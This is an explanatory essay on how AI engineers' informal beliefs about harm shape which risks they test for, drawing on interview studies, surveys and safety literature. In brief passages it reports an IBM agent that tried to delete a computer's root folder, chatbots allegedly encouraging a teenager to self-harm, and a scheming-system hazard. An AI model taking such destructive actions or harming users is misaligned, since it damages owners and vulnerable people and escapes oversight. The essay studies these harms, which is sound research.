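# How engineers' beliefs about AI harm shape which risks get tested

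## What is a folk theory of harm, and how can it decide what gets tested?

A folk theory of harm is a generalisation about how a technology hurts people, which a group draws from experience and acts on without checking it systematically. An AI engineer might assume, for instance, that harm requires an attacker, or that it begins when a model gets an answer wrong. These assumptions matter because nobody can test an AI system for everything, so somebody has to choose which failures to look for before a company releases a chatbot or a hiring tool. The engineers, data scientists, designers and evaluators who make that choice (practitioners, for short) presumably start from what they already believe about what causes harm.

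Anthropologists and psychologists first used the idea of a folk theory to explain how people manage things they have never formally studied.

### Thermostats and hackers

Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, interviewed Michigan residents about heating and found two theories of the thermostat. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the temperature and switches the furnace on and off to keep it steady. In the valve theory, the dial controls how much heat comes out, as a tap controls water. Engineers consider the feedback theory simplified but essentially right. People who hold the valve theory turn the dial well past the temperature they want when they come into a cold house, because they expect it to warm up faster, and then turn it down again.

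Kempton used "folk" to mean that a group shares the theory and picks it up from everyday experience or conversation. He called it a "theory" because it uses abstractions that apply to many similar situations, allow predictions and guide behaviour. He contrasted folk theories with "institutionalized" ones, which specialists learn from scientific literature or controlled experiments.

Kempton's evidence was limited for such a well-known study. Of the 12 people in his focused interviews, 2 described the valve theory in full and at least 3 more described part of it. From these interviews, a Welsh study of 38 houses and a survey of 43 American students, he estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the theory. He also had automatic thermostat records from 26 houses in New Jersey. In one house, somebody changed the setting at least once an hour whenever anyone was likely to be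 awake, as someone who held the valve theory might. But Kempton had never interviewed that household, and he conceded that a quarrel over the temperature could have produced the same record.

Two of his observations carry over to engineers. One is that a folk theory can be wrong about the mechanism and still lead to the right conclusion. People who hold the valve theory think a lower setting must burn less fuel, so they correctly conclude that turning the heat down at night saves money. One informant's husband, reasoning from the more accurate feedback theory, had wrongly concluded that it saved nothing. Calling an engineer's assumption a folk theory therefore doesn't imply that it is true or false.

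People may also not know they have a theory. The clearest believer in the valve theory, whom Kempton called Bill, said he was ignorant about thermostats. But when Kempton asked what he did with the dial, Bill gave a detailed account, with a car's gas pedal as the main analogy. He remembered that his parents' furnace had switched itself on and off during the night, which ought to have counted against his view, but he supposed that their thermostat was a more sophisticated kind. Seven months later he said he had probably gone back to his old habits.

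Rick Wash applied the same approach to computer security. For *Folk Models of Home Computer Security* (2010), he interviewed home computer users and identified eight models, four of viruses and four of hackers. Some people thought hackers pursue only rich or important targets, so they saw little reason to protect an ordinary home machine. Others thought hackers were more like burglars who might break into any computer to steal financial details, so they had more reason to take precautions. Wash found that users relied on these models to decide which security software to run and which expert advice to ignore. The models did not account for botnets, which are networks of hijacked home computers that criminals use against third parties. Wash argued that this gap helps explain why botnets are so hard to get rid of. Users who expect hackers to want something from the machine's owner have no reason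 to worry about an attack that uses their machine against someone else.

A later survey by Wash and Rader (2015), *Too Much Knowledge?*, asked a large representative sample of US internet users about their beliefs about viruses and hackers and the precautions they took. Many held only weak beliefs, and these people were the least likely to report taking precautions. The survey relied on self-reports, and it cannot establish that firm beliefs lead people to take precautions, since people who take precautions may also form firmer beliefs about what they are for.

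### From the public to the technologists

Thermostat owners and home computer users are laypeople, but Arie Rip, a philosopher of science and technology at the University of Twente, applied the idea of folk theories to experts. In *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (2006), he argued that nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, was full of them. He described them as expectations "based in some experience, but not necessarily systematically checked" (quoted in the blog post *Nanophobia-phobia?*, 2006).

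Rip's main example concerned genetically modified food. Nanotechnologists and policy makers had watched that technology meet public resistance, and they concluded that the public greets a new technology with "wow" and later turns to "yuck". They expected nanotechnology to go the same way unless its promoters behaved differently. Rip considered this a theory because it predicts that the pattern will recur, and a folk theory because it developed in the course of people's work and serves their purposes. He also thought it was bad history, since genetic engineering had been critically debated from the start.

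Another of Rip's examples was the belief that the public is frightened of nanotechnology. According to *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists*, a summary of his article on the blog Soft Machines, insiders worried that a film of Michael Crichton's thriller *Prey* would set off a backlash. But more of the book's readers finished it feeling interested and positive than the reverse. Rip had similarly found in 1982 that chemists thought the public was much more hostile to chemistry than it was.

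According to Rip, folk theories characteristically "provide orientation for future action". Nanotechnologists who expected a "yuck" reaction used that expectation to decide what to do next.

Engineers can hold folk theories, as Bill does, because their expertise is narrow. A machine-learning engineer has an institutionalised theory of how models learn, from textbooks and experiments, but may have no such theory of how a teenager comes to harm over three months of conversation with a chatbot. Kempton made a similar point about heating, that a theory that is good for designing thermostats may be a poor one for using them.

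### Harm, hazard, risk and the kinds of test

Safety engineers have settled definitions for the basic terms. In ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. (The previous edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (1999), specified "physical injury".) A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. In an example from *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), the hazard is a language model's tendency to produce text biased against some group. The risk depends on how likely the text is to hurt somebody and how badly.

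AI researchers apply these words less consistently. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that their most advanced systems are safe, uses the example of goal misspecification, where developers give a system the wrong objective. This is a well-established hazard, but it is unclear whether it is a hazard in every system or only in a superintelligent system that is deliberately scheming.

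An evaluation is any planned test of an AI system's behaviour, abilities or effects. A benchmark is an evaluation with fixed tasks and scoring, so that people can compare systems. In red teaming, people or programs try to make a system behave badly. Benchmarks can reveal only what their tasks cover. Red teamers can explore more freely, though usually within written instructions.

### Threat models, taxonomies and values

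A folk theory is easy to confuse with a threat model or with a company's rules for choosing which threats to consider. A threat model states explicitly who or what could cause harm, by what route and to whom. Because it is written down, colleagues can dispute it and compare it with what later happens. Companies may also write down their rules for choosing threats. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of advanced-model developers' plans for managing severe risks, reproduces five criteria for tracking a risk. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new" (not already possible with existing tools), and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Such criteria may well be based on folk theories, but outsiders can read them and object to them, which they cannot do with an unspoken assumption.

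A risk taxonomy is a published classification of harms. Abercrombie and colleagues' 2024 taxonomy, for example, has domains such as physical, psychological and autonomy harm, each divided into narrower kinds. A taxonomy does not establish which harms are likely in a given product. A team can adopt one with dozens of entries and then test for only four, and a folk theory might explain why the team chose those four.

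Folk theories also differ from values, which concern what is good or bad rather than how things happen. Bill, for example, believed that turning the dial up high would heat the house faster, but he had what he called a Calvinist feeling that doing so was sinful. So he sometimes set the dial only to the temperature he would eventually want and put up with the cold while the house slowly warmed. Someone who saw only his thermostat settings would have thought he believed in the feedback theory. Similarly, two engineers can fully agree about how a chatbot might harm someone but disagree about whether preventing that harm is worth a month's delay.

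This makes it harder to show that somebody holds a folk theory. A remark in an interview is a start, but the person should apply the same generalisation to several cases, including unfamiliar ones, and others in the group should share it. Questions about concrete situations ("what would you test first here?") are likely to work better than requests for a theory, given how Bill responded to each. The person must also act on the belief. The best evidence would pair people's interviews with the test plans they wrote, and compare them with colleagues who held different beliefs but had the same budget, tools and legal duties. A missing test proves little by itself, because a team may know about a hazard but lack the money or method to test for it.

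### Five steps from a belief to a test

ISO/IEC set out a procedure for making a product safe: identify the users, consider how they will use and misuse it, identify the hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, and reduce any that are not tolerable. They also note that "safe" means protected from "recognized hazards", so safety depends heavily on which hazards people recognise. When the procedure is applied to AI testing, a belief about harm can influence each of these five steps. For example, an imaginary team building a companion chatbot might assume that harm comes from attackers.

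1. Which hazards go on the list. The team writes down data theft and users who trick the chatbot into giving dangerous instructions. It may never think of the lonely user who talks to the chatbot for hours a day and gradually stops seeing friends, since nobody in that story is attacking anything.
2. How severe the team judges each hazard to be. Suppose a colleague does raise the lonely user. The others can still rank the case near the bottom, as a sad personal matter that the product did not cause.
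3. Which test the team chooses. Red teaming suits attackers well. Withdrawal from friends takes months, and an afternoon of attempted attacks will not reveal it. Someone would have to follow real users over time.
4. What counts as a failure. If failure means forbidden content, then a warm reply that coaxes the user into staying another hour is a pass. A tester with a different idea of harm could fail the same transcript.
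5. What result would delay release. The team may even record signs of dependence and launch on schedule, because it agreed beforehand that only a successful attack would stop the launch.

An omission from the list is the most serious of these, since it removes the hazard from everything that follows. It is also the hardest to study, because a decision to release despite a bad result usually leaves a written record, while a hazard that nobody thought of leaves none. Developers can make up for omissions by deliberately searching for hazards outside their lists, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one framework 0% on this point because the framework mentioned no procedure for finding new kinds of risk before release.

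Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested part of this chain by experiment in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They kept the attacking program and its method fixed, varied only the written instructions, and found that the share of successful attacks changed. They concluded that risk coverage is "a design decision rather than a discovery". The experiment is good evidence that wording affects results, at least when the red teamer is a program, but it does not show where the wording came from. An author's beliefs about harm may have shaped it, as may a client's request or last year's template.

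In one clear case, beliefs about risk made little difference. *Scientists' Understandings of Risk of Nanomaterials* (Johansson and Boholm, 2017) draws on two years of fieldwork in Swedish and Californian laboratories, including interviews with 74 nanoscientists and 29 toxicologists. The nanoscientists, mostly engineers who made the materials, played down the danger. The toxicologists had watched nanoparticles kill cells and regarded some of them as potentially very dangerous. Yet both groups followed the same kind of safety protocols, because both saw following protocol as part of doing science. The strictness of the rules seemed to depend on how many people shared the laboratory.

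Even there, belief had a marginal effect. A toxicologist looking at nanoclay under an electron microscope saw a landscape of sharp needles, and gave this as the reason for wearing a mask and working in a fume box that day, precautions the scientist had not taken at the beginning. The general protocols left room for this kind of personal judgement. AI testing probably leaves more room than a chemistry laboratory does, since Feffer and colleagues describe red teaming as generally lacking structure. Beliefs may therefore matter more in AI testing, though this is a guess. How strongly belief acts at each of the five steps is an empirical question, and the answer may vary by step. For example, a team's beliefs may govern its list of hazards while the sales department sets its release date.

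## Do engineers believe that harm must be physical, immediate or directly caused?

Some engineers talk as if harm must be physical, immediate or directly caused, at least when discussing their own product. The most direct evidence comes from two small Finnish interview studies from 2019, which mainly concern physical harm. The other two beliefs need separate treatment because a harm can meet one condition but not another. Asbestos causes physical harm, but the cancer appears decades after people breathe it in. A leaked medical record does damage straight away and has an obvious cause, but the damage isn't physical.

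### Fourteen interviews in Finland

Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson (2019), in *Implementing Ethics in AI*, interviewed eight people on three projects that were building AI prototypes for healthcare. One team was developing a statistical tool to detect social marginalisation, another a speech-recognition tool to help diagnose memory illnesses, and the third a language-processing tool for indoor navigation. The researchers listed each person's concerns and looked for anything the person had done about them.

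None of the teams had discussed how their system might affect users or other stakeholders. Vakkuri and colleagues reported that the developers considered only physical harm relevant and felt that their systems couldn't cause any. A data analyst on the marginalisation project said the tool might affect how a region distributes its funds, or lead a school to do something useless, but that "no one is going to die because of it".

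The analyst had no trouble thinking of harms that weren't physical. The belief that harm must be physical seems to have lowered the analyst's estimate of their severity, rather than keeping them off the list of hazards.

The developers could imagine ways their systems might hurt people socially, but they had no method for analysing or dealing with such harms. They did have methods for preventing programming errors, which they considered their professional responsibility. Perhaps they attended to the problems they knew how to solve, and their remarks about physical harm were partly a justification after the fact. Vakkuri and colleagues blamed the inaction on missing tools and the lack of any formal requirement to do the work. The interviews don't show whether developers came to regard a harm such as a school's wasted effort as minor because they couldn't measure it, or never looked for a way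 to measure it because they already regarded it as minor.

The developers also took one non-physical harm seriously. They knew they held sensitive data and followed the law and company procedures to protect it.

The developers of the memory test also did not look very hard for physical harm. A wrong result could plausibly delay somebody's treatment, and people could take the test unsupervised. But the developers thought it was enough that the user was responsible and that their software did not make the formal diagnosis. They seem to have ruled out a physical harm because it was indirect.

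In the other study, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019) spoke to six people at five companies, ranging from a healthcare firm with fewer than 25 employees to a multinational in the vehicle industry. All six said that ethics was useful to their organisation but that their development practices did not take it into account. Five were concerned about harm their systems might cause. Some respondents, however, saw no direct potential for harm even if the system went wrong, for instance because it was purely digital business software.

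Vakkuri and colleagues concluded that developers think of harm "primarily in terms of physical harm or harm towards humans" and often ignore systemic effects. For example, people may drive differently near self-driving cars, which may then confuse the cars' software. They also wrote in their discussion that developers ignore social and emotional impacts. The published evidence for this is thin, because "harm towards humans" could include humiliation or a lost job, and the passage on harm quotes none of the respondents.

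They also concluded that the possibility of physical harm makes developers feel more personally responsible. This seems plausible, but the evidence comes mostly from one person, the development lead at the healthcare firm, who felt directly responsible for some users' well-being.

Fourteen interviews in one country are limited evidence about engineers in general. The same research group ran both studies with much the same framework, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Both frameworks also left out fairness, so the developers had less occasion to mention discrimination, probably the best-known non-physical harm of AI, than if they had been asked about it.

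### Hard and soft impacts

The philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra, partly in work with te Molder, has tried to explain why people who make technology and policy take some harms more seriously than others. Swierstra (2015) calls the favoured kind hard impacts. Poisonings, explosions and pollution are typical examples. A hard impact meets three conditions:

1. People can quantify it, both how likely it is and how much damage it does.
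2. Nobody seriously disputes that it is a harm. Safety, health and, more recently, the environment are values that nearly everyone accepts.
3. The technology causes it directly, without depending on what users choose to do.

A soft impact is hard to measure, not clearly harmful, or partly dependent on how people use the technology. For example, some people worry that the internet makes people shallow. Shallowness is hard to measure, people disagree about whether the new habits of mind are worse or merely different, and the effect depends on what each person does online.

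According to Swierstra, the conditions arose for practical reasons. Numbers helped officials who assessed new technologies get engineers and policymakers to listen to them. The officials took their idea of harm from John Stuart Mill's principle that the state may step in when somebody clearly harms others. They also limited a technology's risks to what it directly caused, so that companies could not easily deny their part.

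Accountability came to depend on the same conditions. If a boiler explodes, the manufacturer has to answer for it, which gives manufacturers a strong reason to build safer boilers. Swierstra credits this arrangement with making technology safer, healthier and more sustainable. But no one in particular has to answer for soft impacts, which he calls "orphan impacts". He also considers the distinction between hard and soft impacts largely rhetorical, because powerful people use it to mark off the harms they are willing to answer for.

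The line between hard and soft impacts has moved over time. Sustainability once got little notice but is now an important criterion that companies have to answer for. Unnaturalness, by contrast, used to count as a clear harm, but engineers and policymakers now barely react when somebody calls a food unnatural. An impact can also be hard in one respect and soft in another. Biologists may be able to calculate the chance that a genetically modified plant will spread in the wild, while the public disagrees about whether that would be bad.

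Swierstra supports this account with historical examples rather than a survey of engineers, but it fits the Finnish interviews better than a simple rule about bodily injury does. A data leak is a fairly hard impact because the company can count the leaked records, hardly anybody defends it, and the law usually identifies who was responsible for the data. The analyst's example of regional funding is softer. People can measure the funding in euros, but they will disagree about the right distribution, and officials rather than the software make the final decision.

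If this is right, whether engineers take a harm seriously depends partly on whether someone has already learned to measure and regulate it. Sustainability came to be seen as a "hard" concern without becoming more like a physical injury, and some of AI's social harms could too.

### Do they still count only physical harm?

Several surveys since 2019 suggest that people who build technology readily name harms beyond the physical, immediate or directly caused. *What 96 Designers Taught Us About Harm* reports a survey from May and June 2023 in which US designers of consumer-facing digital products picked the one type of harm most important to consider in their work. Privacy came first with 35 votes, and societal, financial, physical and emotional harm were close together behind it. Answers varied by industry, and designers in finance put financial harm first.

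This is counter-evidence to the Finnish studies, but it doesn't refute them. The respondents were designers rather than engineers, and their products did not necessarily use AI. The survey also gave them the five categories, with definitions and examples, so they didn't have to think of privacy themselves. A designer of a budgeting app could believe that only death is really serious and still choose privacy, because the app can't kill anyone. The result does show that people whose product seems unlikely to injure anyone may consider other harms, which the Finnish teams apparently did not. But 50 of the 96 respondents said that their teams discussed ethics and harm only occasionally or never, so their rankings may have had little effect on what they tested.

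AI researchers also name non-physical harms when they are required to. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, made authors add a statement of broader impact to their papers. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) examined 300 of these statements and found that 72 discussed bias or fairness, 58 privacy, 30 the environment and 19 employment. These counts include hoped-for benefits as well as harms. An earlier analysis cited in the paper found that influential machine-learning papers hardly ever discussed effects on society. The absence of these effects from ordinary papers was therefore weak evidence that researchers couldn't think of any.

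Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, surveyed 76 AI practitioners from universities and industry and 212 members of the public. Both groups were mostly European. Of the practitioners, 46% thought AI's present effect on society was negative, compared with 83% of the public. Respondents were most negative about AI's effect on the integrity of information, meaning whether people can trust what they read and see. The two groups were concerned about broadly similar areas. But the survey did not ask what the practitioners tested for, and someone can worry about fake news in general without thinking that their own product contributes to it.

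Interviews about particular products are a better test of whether the 2019 pattern has persisted. For *Don't Forget the Teachers*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2025) interviewed employees of six education-technology providers that were building on language models, as well as 23 educators, between November 2023 and February 2024. All six providers were trying to prevent toxic or biased content, privacy violations and false statements, none of which is a physical harm. One interviewee feared that if the product told a student something inappropriate, a single tweet about it could end the product.

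The providers were limited in a different way, because they concentrated on harms that someone can detect by reading the model's output. Most used off-the-shelf toxicity detectors and adopted the detectors' definition of toxicity, which covers open insults, threats and profanity. They were less sure what to do about subtle stereotyping. Only two reported looking at harms from the way students interacted with the product, and both were concerned with cheating. The educators felt fairly well equipped to handle bad outputs, since they could check material first or discuss its errors with a class. They were more worried that the tools would stunt students' social development, add to teachers' workload, reduce teachers' autonomy and widen inequalities between schools and students. No provider raised any of these four concerns unprompted.

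Five of the six providers considered more than their tool's output and brought up the need to find out whether the tool helped students learn. One planned to compare the results of students who used its chatbot with those of students who used older, static versions of the tool. But the providers had no agreed way of measuring learning.

Other practitioners are trying to measure representational harms, such as demeaning stereotypes of a social group. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025) reports interviews about their difficulties with publicly available measuring instruments. These practitioners evidently don't think a harm has to be physical to be worth testing for, and their problem is closer to the Finnish developers' problem with methods.

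Few of the practitioners whom researchers have questioned since 2019 literally believe that only physical harm counts. Nobody seems to have asked a comparable group of developers the questions from the Finnish study, so it's hard to say whether beliefs changed or language models just made insults and falsehoods harder to overlook.

### Harm that takes time

There is less evidence about immediacy. None of these researchers directly asked developers whether damage that takes years to appear counts as harm, so developers' views have to be inferred from what they postpone or leave out.

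*That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 20 computer science researchers at North American universities, nine of whom worked mainly on AI. All 20 said it was important to consider the unintended consequences of their research, and 18 had already experienced some, but none looked for such consequences proactively. Nearly all explained that their work was at too early a stage to do enough harm to worry about, but none could say at what stage they should start worrying.

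One researcher released a demonstration of a prototype and expected few people to try it. The public sent it more than a million inputs designed to make it fail, and the researcher spent nights fixing it and answering critics on Twitter.

Do and colleagues connected this attitude with what the sociologist Robert Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". Merton meant that people may want an immediate result so much that they don't consider what else will follow. For these researchers the immediate result was often a publication. This is different from believing that harm itself must be immediate, since a researcher rushing to meet a deadline may know that harm can build up slowly. Some interviewees also relied on their university's ethics board to catch problems, although US rules bar such boards from considering a study's effects on society at large.

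The NeurIPS statements are weak evidence too. Nanayakkara and colleagues found that only 31 of the 300 mentioned when an impact might occur, and these seldom did more than distinguish immediate from long-term effects. The omission in the other 269 doesn't show that their authors believed harm was immediate. They may not have thought about timing, and the conference mentioned "future societal consequences" in its instructions but didn't ask for dates.

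Researchers may also recognise slow harms but not classify them as safety problems. *Whose Safety?* (2026), an analysis of 2,182 AI safety papers, found that their abstracts tend to describe what a model does, such as producing a bad output, rather than whom it affects. It found no stated harm in 37% of the papers. Researchers had documented cumulative harms to Black communities in healthcare, hiring and speech recognition, but had mostly published this work as ethics and called the problem bias. A safety team that reads only safety papers might miss this work.

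Slow harms are also difficult to observe. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) distinguishes emotional harms that occur in one exchange from those that develop over a conversation or over months of use. In the slowest cases, users may not notice that a chatbot is changing their opinions or what they expect from other people. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), a long-term study of specialists who used AI, describes "asymptomatic" effects on workers that develop into chronic harm. A short test would miss these effects, as it would miss the lonely chatbot user's gradual withdrawal from friends, even if the test's designer was very worried about such harms.

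*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) makes the clearest argument that a focus on vivid catastrophes and identifiable incidents may lead people to overlook damage that accumulates through everyday use. The paper draws on the history of social media and notes that repeated use of AI is not necessarily harmful. Its argument is a reasonable hypothesis about what developers miss, but research has yet to show how many of them think this way.

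### Harm that passes through other people

The evidence is somewhat better that developers discount harm when another person's decision comes between their system and the damage. The respondents in the second Finnish study took steps to prevent harm, but Vakkuri and colleagues found that they ultimately left responsibility with the user. Doctors, for example, had to make their own informed decisions about the system's output. The developers were therefore relying on users to catch errors, even though they thought users lacked the technical knowledge to benefit from seeing how the system worked.

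Similarly, some NeurIPS authors with theoretical papers claimed only that their work had no direct negative impact. One group described possible ethical problems as an indirect and unpredictable side effect.

However, many of the same people do count harm that requires an attacker. Nanayakkara and colleagues found that misuse by malicious actors, for instance to spread fake news, was a common theme. Four of the six respondents in the second Finnish study discussed threats to cybersecurity. A forged video does harm only after someone chooses to make it and show it to others, so its harm is at least as indirect as that of a misleading diagnosis. Perhaps the cause is easier to explain when there is an attacker, because there is a culprit and a definite event, and both are missing when an ordinary user relies on a tool a little too much.

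Developers may also agree that an indirect harm is real but disagree about who is responsible for it. In the interviews for *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), participants largely agreed that AI was affecting mental health and spreading misinformation, but they found it hard to say who was responsible. One described AI systems as "bits on bits on bits on bits", built in so many layers that responsibility became diffuse. Others, including some developers, held developers responsible because only they know how the system works. One developer, Manish, argued that his peers could not blame the data.

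A company can also treat directness as a matter of degree. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models. Under that guidance, the model should consider whether it would be the proximate cause of a harm, among other factors such as the harm's probability, severity, reversibility and breadth. The guidance adds that being a distant cause isn't good either. It covers how the model should behave, not what Anthropic's staff should test, but a test team could weigh hazards the same way. Tracing a long chain of causes is feasible, since IBM developers each did it for one risk in *The Perils of Agency* (2026).

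### Is it reasonable to put physical harm first?

A team with a limited budget has good reasons to start with physical harm. Death and many injuries are irreversible. Physical harm is also easier to agree on. Swierstra quotes Karl Popper's remark that people who suffer "can judge for themselves", and that others can hardly deny that they wouldn't want to change places with them. People agree much less about what makes a friendship shallow or an education good, and a team that tests for shallow friendships or bad education may end up imposing its own tastes on users. Physical harm also tends to have a clear cause, so engineers know what to fix. Evaluators who grade risks by injury, and legislators who define catastrophe partly by the number of deaths, can give the same reasons.

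The argument from agreement is weaker than it looks, because institutions already recognise many other harms. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 AI incidents, uses categories from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. Those categories include psychological, reputational and economic harm as well as injury and death. But people can agree that something is a harm without agreeing on how bad it is, so a defender of the argument could accept all of these categories and still rank death as the worst.

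A more serious problem is that psychological harm can end in physical injury. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) lists reported cases. A chatbot allegedly told a 15-year-old boy in Texas that his parents were ruining his life and encouraged him to harm himself, which he began to do. Another person died after a false belief about a relationship with an AI led them to make a risky journey.

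The physical-harm rule is meant to prevent injury and death. But a team that asked only whether its chatbot could physically hurt anyone might well say no, because a chatbot has no moving parts and prescribes no drugs. The Finnish analyst made the same kind of judgement in saying that nobody would die. That may have been correct for a tool that detects social marginalisation, but an engineer can't establish it just from the fact that a product is software.

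The cause is also less clear in these cases than in a typical industrial accident. Some of the accounts are allegations or come from bereaved families, and a person in distress usually has more than one source of trouble. In Swierstra's terms, the injury is undisputed but the causation is soft. A list of cases also doesn't show how often such harm occurs, because it leaves out people who used the same chatbots and were unharmed or felt better. Uncertainty about the cause of a death is still a reason to investigate, especially when the possible harm is so severe, though a defender of the rule could fairly say that engineers should not redesign a product around a handful of contested accounts.

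The defence therefore works much better for ranking harms than for deciding which ones to look for. A team can reasonably treat a death as worse than a month of low mood and spend its money accordingly. But to rank hazards properly, it has to check whether each one could lead to injury by any route, including through the user's state of mind, so it has to examine psychological effects before it knows which will end in injury. Even then, the ranking helps little with harms that stay psychological. The same list of cases includes a 17-year-old who developed severe anxiety and depression while using companion chatbots, and depression can be worse than many physical injuries.

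## When do product developers treat a risk as theirs to deal with?

Even developers who accept that software can cause depression or unfair treatment may not think preventing these harms is their job. They may worry mainly about the product failing and expect users or other teams to deal with other risks.

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *The Perils of Agency*. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University and IBM, interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams. All of them built AI agents, which use a language model to plan and carry out a series of actions with tools such as databases and web services. For example, one agent answered questions about credit cards, and another responded to alerts from computer systems.

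### Ranking risks at IBM

Before the interview, each developer filled in a questionnaire. They described their product and chose the three principles that concerned them most about it from a list of eight, which included fairness, accountability, and privacy and security. They then rated the relevance of the risks listed under those three principles.

In an interview of about an hour, each developer ranked five risks by their importance "for this particular AI agent" and explained the order. The researchers had drawn the five at random from the risks that developer had rated as relevant.

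Then they chose one risk that their team had tried to reduce and drew a "bow-tie" diagram of it, with the risk in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. They added what the team had done to stop each cause from leading to the risk and to limit each consequence. For example, if the risk were that an agent deletes the wrong file, a cause might be a vague request from the user, and a confirmation step might prevent the mistaken deletion. Lost work would be a consequence, and an undo function would limit it.

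The most common concern was inaccuracy, which 19 of the 35 developers raised. Sixteen mentioned actions that nobody could explain or trace, 14 mentioned leaks of sensitive information, and 10 mentioned attacks on the tools and data that an agent uses. Developers thought agents made the familiar problem of inaccuracy worse, because an early mistake can spoil every later step. One of them set a minimum performance of 80% and said an agent below it would be "actively harming your system", meaning a computer system.

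When developers explained their rankings, 14 said a risk mattered more if it would make the agent worse at its task. Thirteen considered whether it would put users off, 12 considered how bad a failure it could cause in real use, and 11 considered whether it could break regulations. Nine mentioned clients' concerns or current business priorities.

Lee and colleagues concluded that developers ranked risks by "implicit models of business success", which the researchers inferred from the reasons people gave. Roughly, developers considered a risk important if it could stop the product from working, being legal, attracting users or satisfying clients. The pattern probably extends beyond agents and IBM. In their 2019 study of five companies, Vakkuri and colleagues also found that developers typically thought about responsibility in terms of money, customer relations and the law.

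It's less clear that this is a theory of harm. A developer might believe that people get hurt when products malfunction, or might just know what their employer rewards. It's hard to tell which from the interviews, partly because the researchers asked how important risks were for a particular product. Someone who thinks unemployment is far worse than a slow chatbot could still put slowness first when answering that question.

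Ranking risks by their effect on the business catches many real harms. The developer of the credit card agent said false answers were intolerable because they could cost users heavily. Another team's agent tried to find and delete a computer's root folder, which is bad for both the product and the computer's owner.

Treating harm as product failure works less well for harms that occur when the product succeeds. An agent that answers customers accurately and cheaply is more likely to replace support staff than one that keeps making mistakes. A team that thinks of harm this way could therefore fix every failure it finds and make job losses more likely.

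### Why job losses and privacy came late

Lee and colleagues reported that the developers put product and business risks ahead of wider ones such as job displacement and end-user privacy. They contrasted this with an earlier survey of about 10,000 people in ten countries, in which job availability and privacy were among the public's top concerns about AI. They thought wider harms had few occasions to come up because the developers' methods for identifying risks centred on the product's usefulness, adoption and deployment. They did not conclude that the developers were unaware of these harms.

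The design of the exercise may also have contributed, since developers could rank only risks under the three principles they had chosen. Performance and testing was the most popular principle, with 24 choices. Only three developers chose human, social and environmental wellbeing, which covered jobs. As a result, job displacement appeared on only one of the 35 ranking boards, where it came fourth out of five.

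The other 32 developers found other principles more concerning, which is some evidence of their priorities, but they never had to compare job losses directly with risks such as redundant actions. One of the three who chose wellbeing was working on a healthcare agent and ranked the loss of human agency (people's ability to think critically and act independently) as the top risk. So a wider harm could rank first if it was among the risks being compared, though this is only one case.

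The claim about privacy needs more qualification. A leak of confidential information was on 16 of the boards and ranked first on 13, so many developers gave at least one kind of privacy risk very high priority. But the listed privacy risks were all leaks or attacks, and none concerned how much an agent learns about its users or what a company does with that knowledge. "Confidential information" also included companies' own secrets, and one developer put leaks first because clients always worried about them. Developers seem to have ranked privacy high where losing it would look like a security failure to a client, and the exercise seems to have given them little chance to rank other kinds of privacy risk.

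Privacy also ranked high in other surveys. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners, including four surveys that compared how they ranked different principles. Privacy came first in all four, which the reviewers connected with privacy law.

The surveys match the IBM interviews less closely on fairness. In one of the four surveys, from 2022, practitioners tended to put fairness ahead of performance. At IBM, only two of the 35 developers chose fairness as a principle, and both ranked discriminatory actions last. The samples differ, but what people were asked may also matter. People may care about fairness in AI generally without thinking it has much to do with their own IT-support tool.

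### Do developers attend only to what is easy to fix?

The Finnish developers seemed to concentrate on problems they already knew how to solve, but some at IBM did the opposite. Lee and colleagues found that nine of the IBM developers considered how hard a risk would be to reduce, and that developers sometimes ranked a risk higher because its remedy was poorly understood, or lower because the remedy was easy. One developer put leaks of proprietary data at the top because an agent can leak data in many unpredictable ways and nobody fully understands how to stop it.

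This is evidence against the idea that developers attend only to what is easy, but it isn't strong, because the paper quotes only this one case and clients would have cared about leaks anyway. Ranking a risk highly also doesn't guarantee action, since developers often put off reducing risks because of the cost.

Treating a risk as theirs does not guarantee that developers will test for it. The bow-tie exercise was about what teams did to reduce a risk, and a team can add a confirmation step without testing whether users read it. Ten developers said they struggled to assess risks at all. One, whose agent handled legal and compliance questions, said there was almost no way to tell a correct answer from an incorrect one. The interviews are therefore informative about which hazards developers notice and how severe they consider them, but much less informative about which tests they run or what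 result would delay a release.

They are also developers' own accounts of their work, from a single company that had an AI ethics board. Lee and colleagues recruited only people who had already worked on the risks of agents. Developers elsewhere may well notice fewer risks.

### The belief that a human will catch the error

Some developers treat a risk as somebody else's problem because they assume a person will catch the system's mistakes before they do any damage. For *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, Hopkins and Booth (2021) interviewed 17 people at startups, a city government and other organisations with fewer resources than the big technology companies. Five of them thought a biased model could still be safe because a human could overrule it or stop using it.

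Four of these five had also said they were worried about releasing biased models. So they still saw bias as a hazard, but the belief apparently made it seem less dangerous.

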